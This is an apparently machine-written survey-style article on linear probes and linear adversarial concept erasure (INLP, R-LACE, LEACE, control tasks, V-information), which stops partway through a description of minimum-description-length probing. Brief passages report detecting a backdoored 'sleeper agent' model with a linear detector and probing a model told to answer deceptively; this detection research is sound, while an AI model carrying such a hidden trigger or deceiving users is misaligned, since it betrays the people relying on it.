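# Linear adversarial classifiers as probes of hidden representations, and the concepts they miss

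## What is a linear adversary, and what does it do with a hidden representation?

A linear adversary is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a property of the input from a neural network's internal vectors after another procedure has altered those vectors to hide that property. If the classifier does no better than guessing, researchers take this as a sign that the property is gone. The same kind of classifier trained on unaltered vectors is called a linear probe, and researchers take its success as a sign that the property is present. Both practices took shape in the mid-2010s.

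### Vectors, labels and weighted sums

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list a layer produces for a given input is that input's hidden representation at that layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it as emb(x), a vector with d coordinates. In one well-known set of word vectors d is 300, and in current language models it is in the thousands. The coordinates get their values through training, and nobody assigns a meaning to each one.

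A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, whether a sentence is true, or whether a writer is a man or a woman. The labels come from outside the network, and the way they divide the inputs can greatly affect how accurately a linear classifier recovers them. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at the fourth of seven layers reached 99%.

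A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. For example, a toy network might represent each noun by two numbers, and a classifier for plural nouns might have weights 2 and −1 and constant −1. If "dogs" has the representation (1.5, 0.5), its score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the classifier labels it "plural". If "dog" has the representation (0.5, 2), its score is 2 × 0.5 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the classifier labels it "singular". The points with a score of zero form a straight line in the plane, or a flat surface when there are more coordinates. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the scores into an 82% probability of "plural" for "dogs" and 12% for "dog".

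Training means finding weights that make a loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A loss is convex if its graph curves upwards like a bowl, with no separate dips. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, any minimum that training reaches is the best one. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that puts a nonlinear function between two or more rounds of weighted sums. It can separate classes with curved boundaries, but a minimum that its training reaches may not be the best one.

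Many studies report a classifier's accuracy. Others report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the representations of two contrasting sets of prompts, neither of which had to contain the trigger, and used the difference between the averages as the weights of a linear detector. The detector identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

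### The classifier as probe

Belinkov (2021) traces the method in *Probing Classifiers* to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The set-up has hardly changed since. The original model has its own task and data. A second classifier, with a second data set, takes the model's representations as input and predicts the concept. The original model stays frozen throughout.

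The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They blocked training signals from the probe to the model so that training the probe would not change the model. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, they fitted a probe to the output of each block and had it predict the photograph's category. The probe's error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. It fell at almost every step in between, even though the network's training did not directly push the middle layers to make the categories linearly separable.

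Researchers have sometimes read more into a probe's performance than it supports. Belinkov found that they described good performance as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms, and poor performance as evidence that a property was either absent or present but unusable.

### The classifier as adversary

Work on removing concepts from representations started with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied 300-dimensional word vectors computed from Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and looked for the direction along which the ten differences varied most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it to be the direction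 of gender. Even a single pair works as a crude linear classifier. If the vectors have equal length, a word is closer to "she" than to "he" when the weighted sum of its vector's entries is positive, with "she" minus "he" as the weights. This check sorted 92% of 100 gendered words correctly. To remove gender from words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", they used a projection, which subtracts each vector's component along the gender direction.

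The toy example shows why a projection needs an adversary to check it. Removing each noun's component along the classifier's own direction, (2, −1), moves "dogs" to (0.5, 1) and "dog" to (0.9, 1.8). Both now score −1, as would any other vector in the plane after the same projection, so the old classifier is useless. But the two points are still distinct, and a new classifier with weights −1 and −1 and constant 2 separates them, giving "dogs" a score of 0.5 and "dog" a score of −0.7. This is always possible with only two words, because some line separates any two distinct points. The test becomes meaningful with thousands of labelled words. A researcher trains a fresh classifier on the altered vectors and checks whether it beats a constant guess on words that were not in its training data.

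Another way to hide a concept is to train the network and an adversary together. Training adjusts the encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation, to keep the main task's loss low and the adversary's loss high, while it adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" between the two passes the representation forward unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal that the adversary sends back, which pushes the encoder to raise the adversary's loss.

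Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this works. Their networks read Twitter messages and predicted, for instance, whether a message was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, for which dialect served as a stand-in. When they trained a network without an adversary, a classifier fitted afterwards recovered race from the representations 64.5% of the time. When they trained with an adversary, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the 50% expected from guessing. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same architecture on the same data, it reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training.

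Gender and age remained recoverable in the same way, and so did race with a different main task. Larger adversaries helped in some settings and hurt in others. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the main task no longer trained. All these classifiers were MLPs with one hidden layer, so the result is not directly about linear adversaries. It does give reason to distrust the adversary's own score during training, because the encoder had adapted to one adversary with one set of weights at a time, and that adversary's failure is weak evidence that another would fail.

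*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that change the model during training from "post-hoc" methods, which take a fixed set of vectors and learn a function that removes the concept from them. R-LACE, the paper's own adversarial method, is post-hoc. Post-hoc methods suit anyone who wants to study an existing model, because retraining the encoder would produce a different model.

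Papers in this literature use the word "adversary" differently. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a contest between a linear predictor and a projection, and call the projection, which hides the concept, the "adversary". Elazar and Goldberg use the word only for the classifier used in training, and call the one trained afterwards the "attacker". It is simplest to use "adversary" for any classifier meant to recover the hidden concept, whenever it is trained. This use is unrelated to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer.

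### Encoded, readable and used

Saying that a network "represents" a concept can mean that its vectors contain information about the concept, that a certain kind of classifier can extract that information, or that the network's own output depends on it. In practice, a network can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, separate the first two with the example of an encrypted message. In the classical theory of information, the scrambled text tells as much about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would turn one into the other. To a reader without the key it tells next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class V of permitted predictors. For a representation h and a concept z,

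I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

where H_V(z) is the smallest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing h, and H_V(z | h) the smallest it can reach with h in hand. If V contains every possible predictor, the quantity is the classical one, and it measures what the vector encodes. If V contains only linear classifiers, it measures what a linear classifier can read. A concept can score high on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

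No layer of a network can add information about the input, but deeper layers make categories easier for a linear probe to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but people can recognise the lion only in the photograph. Even untrained layers can make categories easier to read. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random weights brought the error down from 8% to 2%.

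Testing whether a network uses the information a probe can extract requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed one grammatical concept at a time from the final representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time when the word itself was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

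| Concept removed | Majority guess | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe detects the start of a phrase far better than chance, but removing that information does not make BERT's word prediction any worse. Part of speech is just as easy to detect, and removing it severely reduces accuracy. Some of the drop in the last row comes from the number of directions removed. INLP removed 585 there, and removing that many at random already cuts accuracy to 56.5%, but removing the concept itself causes a large further drop. Across the concepts they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation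 between probe accuracy and importance to the task. Despite the result in the first row, BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have used them at an earlier layer, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a removal can also mean that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Much recent work therefore makes weaker claims about probes. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, uses probe accuracy only to measure whether a property can be decoded and draws no causal conclusions from it. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which then have to be tested with interventions.

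A linear probe can give heavy weight to features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden representation into many candidate features of which few are active at once. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weights heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data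 and tested them on the other, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

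## Why is the adversary linear when a concept is to be removed?

As the toy example with "dogs" and "dog" showed, a projection that hides a concept has to defeat every classifier that someone might train afterwards. If researchers consider only linear classifiers, they can write this requirement as a single optimisation problem. They can solve it exactly for some losses and have a workable approximation for others.

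### A game between a classifier and a projection

Ravfogel and colleagues posed the problem in 2022 as a game with two players. One is a linear classifier, which controls the weights θ. The other is a projection, which controls P, a matrix that multiplies each representation before the classifier receives it. With representations x₁, …, x_N and labels y₁, …, y_N, the game is

min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

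The term θᵀPxₙ is the classifier's weighted sum for the nth altered vector, and ℓ is the loss. Training adjusts the classifier's weights θ to make the total loss small and the projection P to make it large.

The rules allow only matrices of the form P = I − WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix and the k rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying a vector by P removes its components along those k directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so a D-dimensional representation keeps D − k dimensions. The researcher sets k in advance, and Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that maximises the loss, because each removed dimension may also carry other information.

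Without such rules, the projection could defeat the classifier by sending every vector to zero, which would erase the concept along with everything else. Once the k directions are fixed, an orthogonal projection changes the vectors as little as possible, because it moves each one to the nearest point in the remaining subspace. The projection succeeds when the classifier's loss equals that of a constant guess. The loss cannot go higher, because the classifier's weights can always be set to zero, which produces that constant guess.

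### What linearity makes easier

A linear classifier trained with a convex loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. So if a fully trained one fails to predict the concept from the altered vectors, no other linear classifier would have reached a lower loss on the same data.

When a nonlinear classifier fails to detect a concept, the concept may still be present, because the classifier may have been trained badly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes nonlinear adversaries that failed on vectors from which other methods had supposedly erased a concept. The adversaries often became more accurate when the experimenters first reduced the number of dimensions. Reducing dimensions cannot add information, so the earlier failures came mainly from difficulty in training. As a safeguard, the experimenters trained three MLPs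 and seven kernel classifiers on each set of vectors and reported the highest of the ten accuracies.

A linear adversary also makes the best projection easier to find. For squared-error loss, Ravfogel and colleagues found an exact solution. If the rows of a matrix X are the centred representations and y is the vector of centred labels, the direction to remove is Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance between representation and label. After this direction is removed, no linear adversary can bring the loss below the variance of the labels, which is the loss from always guessing the mean label.

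Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for the logistic loss, which is more usual in classification. That case is harder because the set of allowed projections is not convex, meaning that the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In a plane, for example, averaging the projection that removes the horizontal coordinate with the one that removes the vertical coordinate gives a matrix that halves both. Training by small steps has to pass through such in-between matrices, so they let the second player choose from the convex hull of the projections, which is the set of all their averages and is called the Fantope.

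The Fantope is easiest to describe through Q = I − P, the part that is removed. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. When P is a true projection, k eigenvalues of Q are 1, so those directions are removed completely, and the rest are 0, so those directions are left unchanged. In the Fantope, the eigenvalues can be any numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to k, so a direction may be partly removed.

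Ravfogel and colleagues argue that the projections were the only source of non-convexity, so the relaxed game is "convex-concave", meaning that the loss is convex in the classifier's weights θ and concave in P. Such games have well-behaved solutions and reliable algorithms. The loss is convex in θ, but it is not generally concave in P. For a fixed classifier, θᵀPx is linear in P, so a convex loss is also convex in P, and P is chosen to maximise it. Maximising a convex function can be hard even over a convex set. The relaxation therefore allows P to be optimised continuously, but it does not guarantee finding the best P.

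If P only halves a direction, the classifier can double the corresponding weight and predict just as well, so P must remove the direction completely to have a lasting effect. In a test on word vectors with k = 6, the optimised matrix was nearly a true projection, with six eigenvalues close to 1 and the others close to 0.

### R-LACE step by step

R-LACE, short for "relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure", is the procedure that Ravfogel and colleagues built on this game. It runs as follows:

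1. Start with random values for θ and P.
2. Hold P fixed and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Hold θ fixed and move P a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring the matrix back into the Fantope, since the last step may have taken it outside. To do this, make the matrix symmetric, subtract the same number from all its eigenvalues, and cut off any that fall below 0 or above 1. Choose the number so that the results add up to k.
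5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. At intervals, freeze P, train the classifier until it stops improving, and record its loss. Keep the P with the highest recorded loss.
6. Round that P to a true projection that removes exactly k directions.

On word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 repetitions with a check after every 1,000. The loss did not settle smoothly, and they saw the two players cycle, as can happen with alternating steps. Still, in every experiment at least one of the checked P's reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of always guessing the majority class. The method therefore depends heavily on the check in step 5, which is trustworthy because the classifier is linear.

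The result can also be inspected, because it consists of k explicit directions. To show what a removed direction looks like, Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of face photographs, shrunk to 50 by 50 grey pixels, for six concepts including glasses, smiles and beards. Removing one direction from the 2,500-dimensional space was enough each time to bring a linear classifier's accuracy within one percentage point of always guessing the majority class. For "glasses", the projection added something like sunglasses to every face, and for "smile" it blurred the area around the mouth. Directions in a hidden layer are harder to interpret because their coordinates have no visible meaning.

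### INLP and its excess removal

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method used in the amnesic probing experiments on BERT, is two years older. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced its cycle of training a linear classifier, projecting the classifier's direction out of the representations, and training a new classifier on what remains. For a concept with two values, each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. For a concept with more values, each round removes up to one dimension per value.

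INLP optimizes only the classifier in the minimax game, then removes the direction the classifier found. The best direction for predicting a concept is generally not the best one to remove. Suppose a representation has two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Let the target y equal x₁. The best linear regression has weights (1, 0), because x₂ adds no information about y once x₁ is known. INLP removes the direction (1, 0), which leaves only x₂. But x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with y, so it still explains a quarter of y's variance. A second round removes x₂ too, leaving nothing of the representation.

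Projecting out the covariance direction gives a better result. The covariance of x₁ with y is 1 and that of x₂ with y is 0.5, so the direction is (1, 0.5). Removing it leaves only the perpendicular combination, x₂ − 0.5x₁, whose covariance with y is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so no linear predictor can use it to predict y. This takes one projection and keeps one of the two dimensions.

INLP has a related problem when its classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, note that the points at the edges of the classes determine the SVM's direction, while the many points in the interior have little effect. If the SVM separates the classes perfectly, removing its direction guarantees only that the next linear classifier makes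 at least one mistake. They propose "mean projection", which removes the difference between the two class means. For a two-valued concept, this is the same direction as the covariance. On word vectors, one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections.

Removing extra dimensions can also produce effects that look like benefits. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that INLP raised the correlation between word-vector distances and human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvement by following their single projection with random ones, so the gain came from having fewer dimensions and was unrelated to gender.

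The excess is more serious for amnesic probing, because the method attributes a drop in performance to the removed concept. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments on BERT, again starting from 94% accuracy and using random removals as the control.

| Concept removed | Method | Directions | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
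|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Syntactic dependency | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Part of speech, fine | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Part of speech, coarse | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so the two largest INLP removals leave little for any prediction to use. In those two cases, removing random directions does more damage than removing the concept. This weakens the original result for fine-grained part of speech, although Elazar and colleagues had removed fewer directions for that task. Mean projection has a smaller effect but still supports their general conclusion that BERT relies on part of speech, though INLP greatly exaggerated how much.

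INLP is still common. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested two more precise methods and counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either. One of the two, LEACE, uses an exact formula for the smallest change that stops a linear classifier from detecting the concept. In a similar test on BERT, *LEACE* (2023) reports that INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech detectable, while the formula removed 17.

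### The gender experiments

Ravfogel and colleagues tested R-LACE against INLP on gender, first in GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors. They ranked the vocabulary along the direction from "she" to "he" and labelled the 7,500 words at the "he" end "male-biased" and the 7,500 at the "she" end "female-biased". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first. After R-LACE removed a single direction, accuracy fell to almost 50%, which is chance. INLP had not reached chance after removing 20 directions. The vectors projected by R-LACE matched human similarity judgements about as well as the originals, with a correlation of 0.392 compared with 0.399 before.

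The experiment is easier than it looks. The experimenters labeled words by their position along one direction and left out those in the middle, which guaranteed that a linear classifier would start with perfect accuracy.

Removing one direction is enough for any two-valued label, because such a label has only one covariance vector with the representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about LEACE, which removes at most one direction in that paper's setting, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance. The number of directions that must be removed depends on the label and is weak evidence of how a network organises gender. Ravfogel and colleagues nevertheless read their result as evidence against their earlier view that gender is spread over many directions.

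The second test used short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. BERT turned each biography into one vector, which the experimenters compressed to 300 dimensions. They removed gender from the vectors, retrained a linear classifier for profession, and tested how well gender could still be predicted. Always guessing the most common label is right 53.5% of the time for gender and 30% for profession.

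| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

The first INLP round has almost no effect, as the example with correlated features would suggest. By the time INLP hides gender, accuracy on professions has fallen by seven points, compared with 0.3 for R-LACE. The results were similar in a BERT model already fine-tuned on the profession task. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered gender accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6% and left profession accuracy at 85.1%.

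These results are now mostly of historical interest. On the same biographies, *LEACE* found that R-LACE comes close to complete erasure but takes about 100 times as long as the exact formula. Recent work tends to use the LEACE formula. For instance, Pont and Garth (2026) use it in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* to measure how much erasing one concept damages another.

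### Why joint training does worse

The biography experiment compared R-LACE with joint training, which changes BERT's own weights to defeat an adversary. During joint training, the adversary's accuracy fell below 55%, a result researchers commonly take as success. New classifiers still recovered gender 99.6% of the time after training with an MLP adversary, and 99.2% of the time after training with a linear one. Using a linear adversary therefore does not by itself prevent gender from being recovered. R-LACE also keeps the original vectors fixed, so the experimenter can stop at any point, train a classifier fully against the current projection, and discard the projection if the classifier succeeds.

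Joint training with nonlinear adversaries is also unstable. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen their adversary by giving its loss more weight in the encoder's training. When they tripled the weight in the race experiment, a new classifier recovered race 60.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% at the normal weight. At five times the weight, the network failed to learn its main task at all.

The same weakness appears in more recent methods that train an adversary to hide private attributes in data. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods on motion-sensor recordings, with gender as the attribute to hide. The adversaries used in training scored between 0 and 18% on a normalised accuracy scale, while new classifiers trained afterwards on the altered recordings scored between 56 and 66%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and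 Interpretability* (2026) describes the same pattern in networks that predict age, and suggests that the adversary may be too small or that the hidden attribute may be correlated with age.

### How far the protection reaches

One practical reason to focus on linear classifiers is that many networks end in a single linear layer, which turns the last hidden representation into an answer. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that if no linear classifier can predict gender from that representation, the last layer cannot base its answer on gender either. They applied INLP to the last hidden representation of a trained network, froze everything before it, and retrained only the last layer.

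The protection holds on average over a data set but may fail within part of it. For example, a linear classifier might be unable to predict gender across all biographies but still be able to predict it among those of nurses. To reduce this risk, the classifier in each INLP round was trained on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession.

Ravfogel and colleagues write that R-LACE "protects against *linear* adversaries" and that they do not expect it to withstand nonlinear ones. In their test on GloVe vectors, R-LACE reduced linear classifiers to chance, but an MLP with one hidden layer still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. They recommend passing the altered vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

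## Why is a linear probe preferred when a concept is to be found?

When researchers want to find a concept in a hidden representation, their evidence is a classifier's success at predicting it. They prefer a linear classifier because it can compute very little by itself, so when it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to identify the concept. Researchers who want to erase a concept prefer linear classifiers for a different reason. They want classifiers to fail, and a linear classifier's failure is easy to verify.

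### The capacity argument

A probe that can compute more functions can succeed on more kinds of representation, so its success shows less about which kind the network has. Suppose a network receives a picture of two numbers and outputs their product. A middle layer might hold each number in its own coordinate, and a later layer might hold the product. A linear probe for the product does poorly at the middle layer and well at the later one, so it shows roughly where the network multiplies. An MLP probe does well at both layers because it can multiply the two numbers itself, so its success at the middle layer doesn't show whether the network has computed the product yet.

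Linear probes have a milder form of the same problem. If the network's task were to add the two numbers, a linear probe for the sum would succeed at the middle layer too, because a sum of two coordinates is a weighted sum.

The Othello network encodes stones as "mine" and "yours", but MLP probes could still tell black from white, because an MLP can work out a stone's colour from that encoding and whose turn it is. Many people who work with probes conclude that the more expressive a probe is, the more its success is evidence about the probe rather than the network.

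Some researchers choose linear probes because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues point out that linearity can also be a purely methodological constraint. They cite Hewitt and Manning's 2019 probe for sentence structure, which was linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself. The constraint makes sense even if the hypothesis is false, although in that case the probe will miss some concepts.

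### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". For each such task they built a "control task" with meaningless labels:

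1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and test it on new sentences.

Each word can be given a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might be an adverb every time it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise the tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

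| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLPs are only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but more than 20 points better at memorising. Their high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, because they could have got much of it by recognising words. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units greatly reduces memorising and barely lowers accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help here. The linear probe can also memorise, scoring 71.2%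 on that task.

On a harder task, finding each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, the more selective probe was clearly less accurate. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the better choice in such a case if the researcher tunes it for selectivity.

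Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging whether or not the layer encodes parts of speech.

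A control task has to be learnable through the shortcut the researcher is worried about, in this case memorising, so each word must keep the same random label wherever it occurs. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word got its own random label, memorising would not help on new sentences, and all probes would score at chance on them.

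*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position as a shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Measured against the second control, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 and 0.263 AUROC for the two models.

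Control tasks rest on the assumption that the representation does not help with random labels, so the probe alone is responsible for learning them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. It extracts linguistic properties by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps with the control task, so selectivity depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

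### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring the classical information that a representation R holds about a property T. This is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), the uncertainty about T before seeing R minus the uncertainty afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the average loss of any probe q is at least as large, which gives a lower bound:

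I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (loss of q)

For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy H(T) is 3.61 bits. The best probe tested on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe would have a higher loss and give a looser bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, and it is a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

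They also object to penalising memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, so a high score on the task doesn't reliably show that a probe is sophisticated.

The argument has a consequence that Pimentel and colleagues draw themselves. By the data processing inequality, the rule that no layer can add information, BERT's vectors hold no more about T than the sentence S does. If BERT also gives different sentences different vectors, as it almost certainly does, then someone with unlimited computation could recover the sentence from the vectors, and nothing is lost either:

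I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, and so would the vectors of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it gave different sentences different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach researchers about the language but nothing about the representation. The quantity that the best probe estimates is therefore of little use to someone who wants to know what training has done to a network.

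Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, and trained 50 MLPs for each estimate. Since the word can in principle be worked out from BERT's vector, BERT must hold at least as much information about the tag as fastText does. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, with the largest gap in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. Even a well-tuned MLP's estimate therefore depends on how easily information can be learned from a representation as well as how much is there. They acknowledge that simple probes may reveal how accessible information is, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

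### What the two sides disagree about

They mention one possible candidate for such a definition, the V-information of Xu and colleagues, which counts only the information that predictors in a chosen class V can extract. Both positions fit into it. Hewitt and Liang want to know what a restricted V can extract, and Pimentel and colleagues want V to contain every possible predictor. Since a linear classifier, an MLP and an unrestricted predictor can all fall back on the same constant guess, the three quantities come in a fixed order:

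I_linear(R → T) ≤ I_MLP(R → T) ≤ I(T; R)

The data processing inequality applies to Shannon mutual information but not to linear V-information, so a layer that multiplies two numbers can raise the linear V-information about their product. Supporters of linear probes and supporters of more expressive probes can therefore both be right about the same network. They disagree about which quantity to call "what the representation encodes", and no experiment can settle that.

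A small V is practical because it gives a tighter upper bound on the error in estimating V-information. With N examples, this bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows with the richness of V. For very rich classes, the bound is too loose to be useful, as one might expect from the negative results for BERT.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of V-information, which measures what predictors in V can extract from a representation beyond what they get from another variable. If that variable is the word itself, this would be a restricted form of the comparison between BERT and fastText.

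### Paying for complexity

V-information depends on the best predictor in the class and ignores how hard that predictor is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take this difficulty into account, so researchers can use a large probe without giving it an unfair advantage. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and a good probe shortens the message because labels that it predicts confidently take few bits to encode. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the message length has to account for it in some way.

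In the "online code", the two agree on the probe's design and training procedure and send the labels in blocks:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
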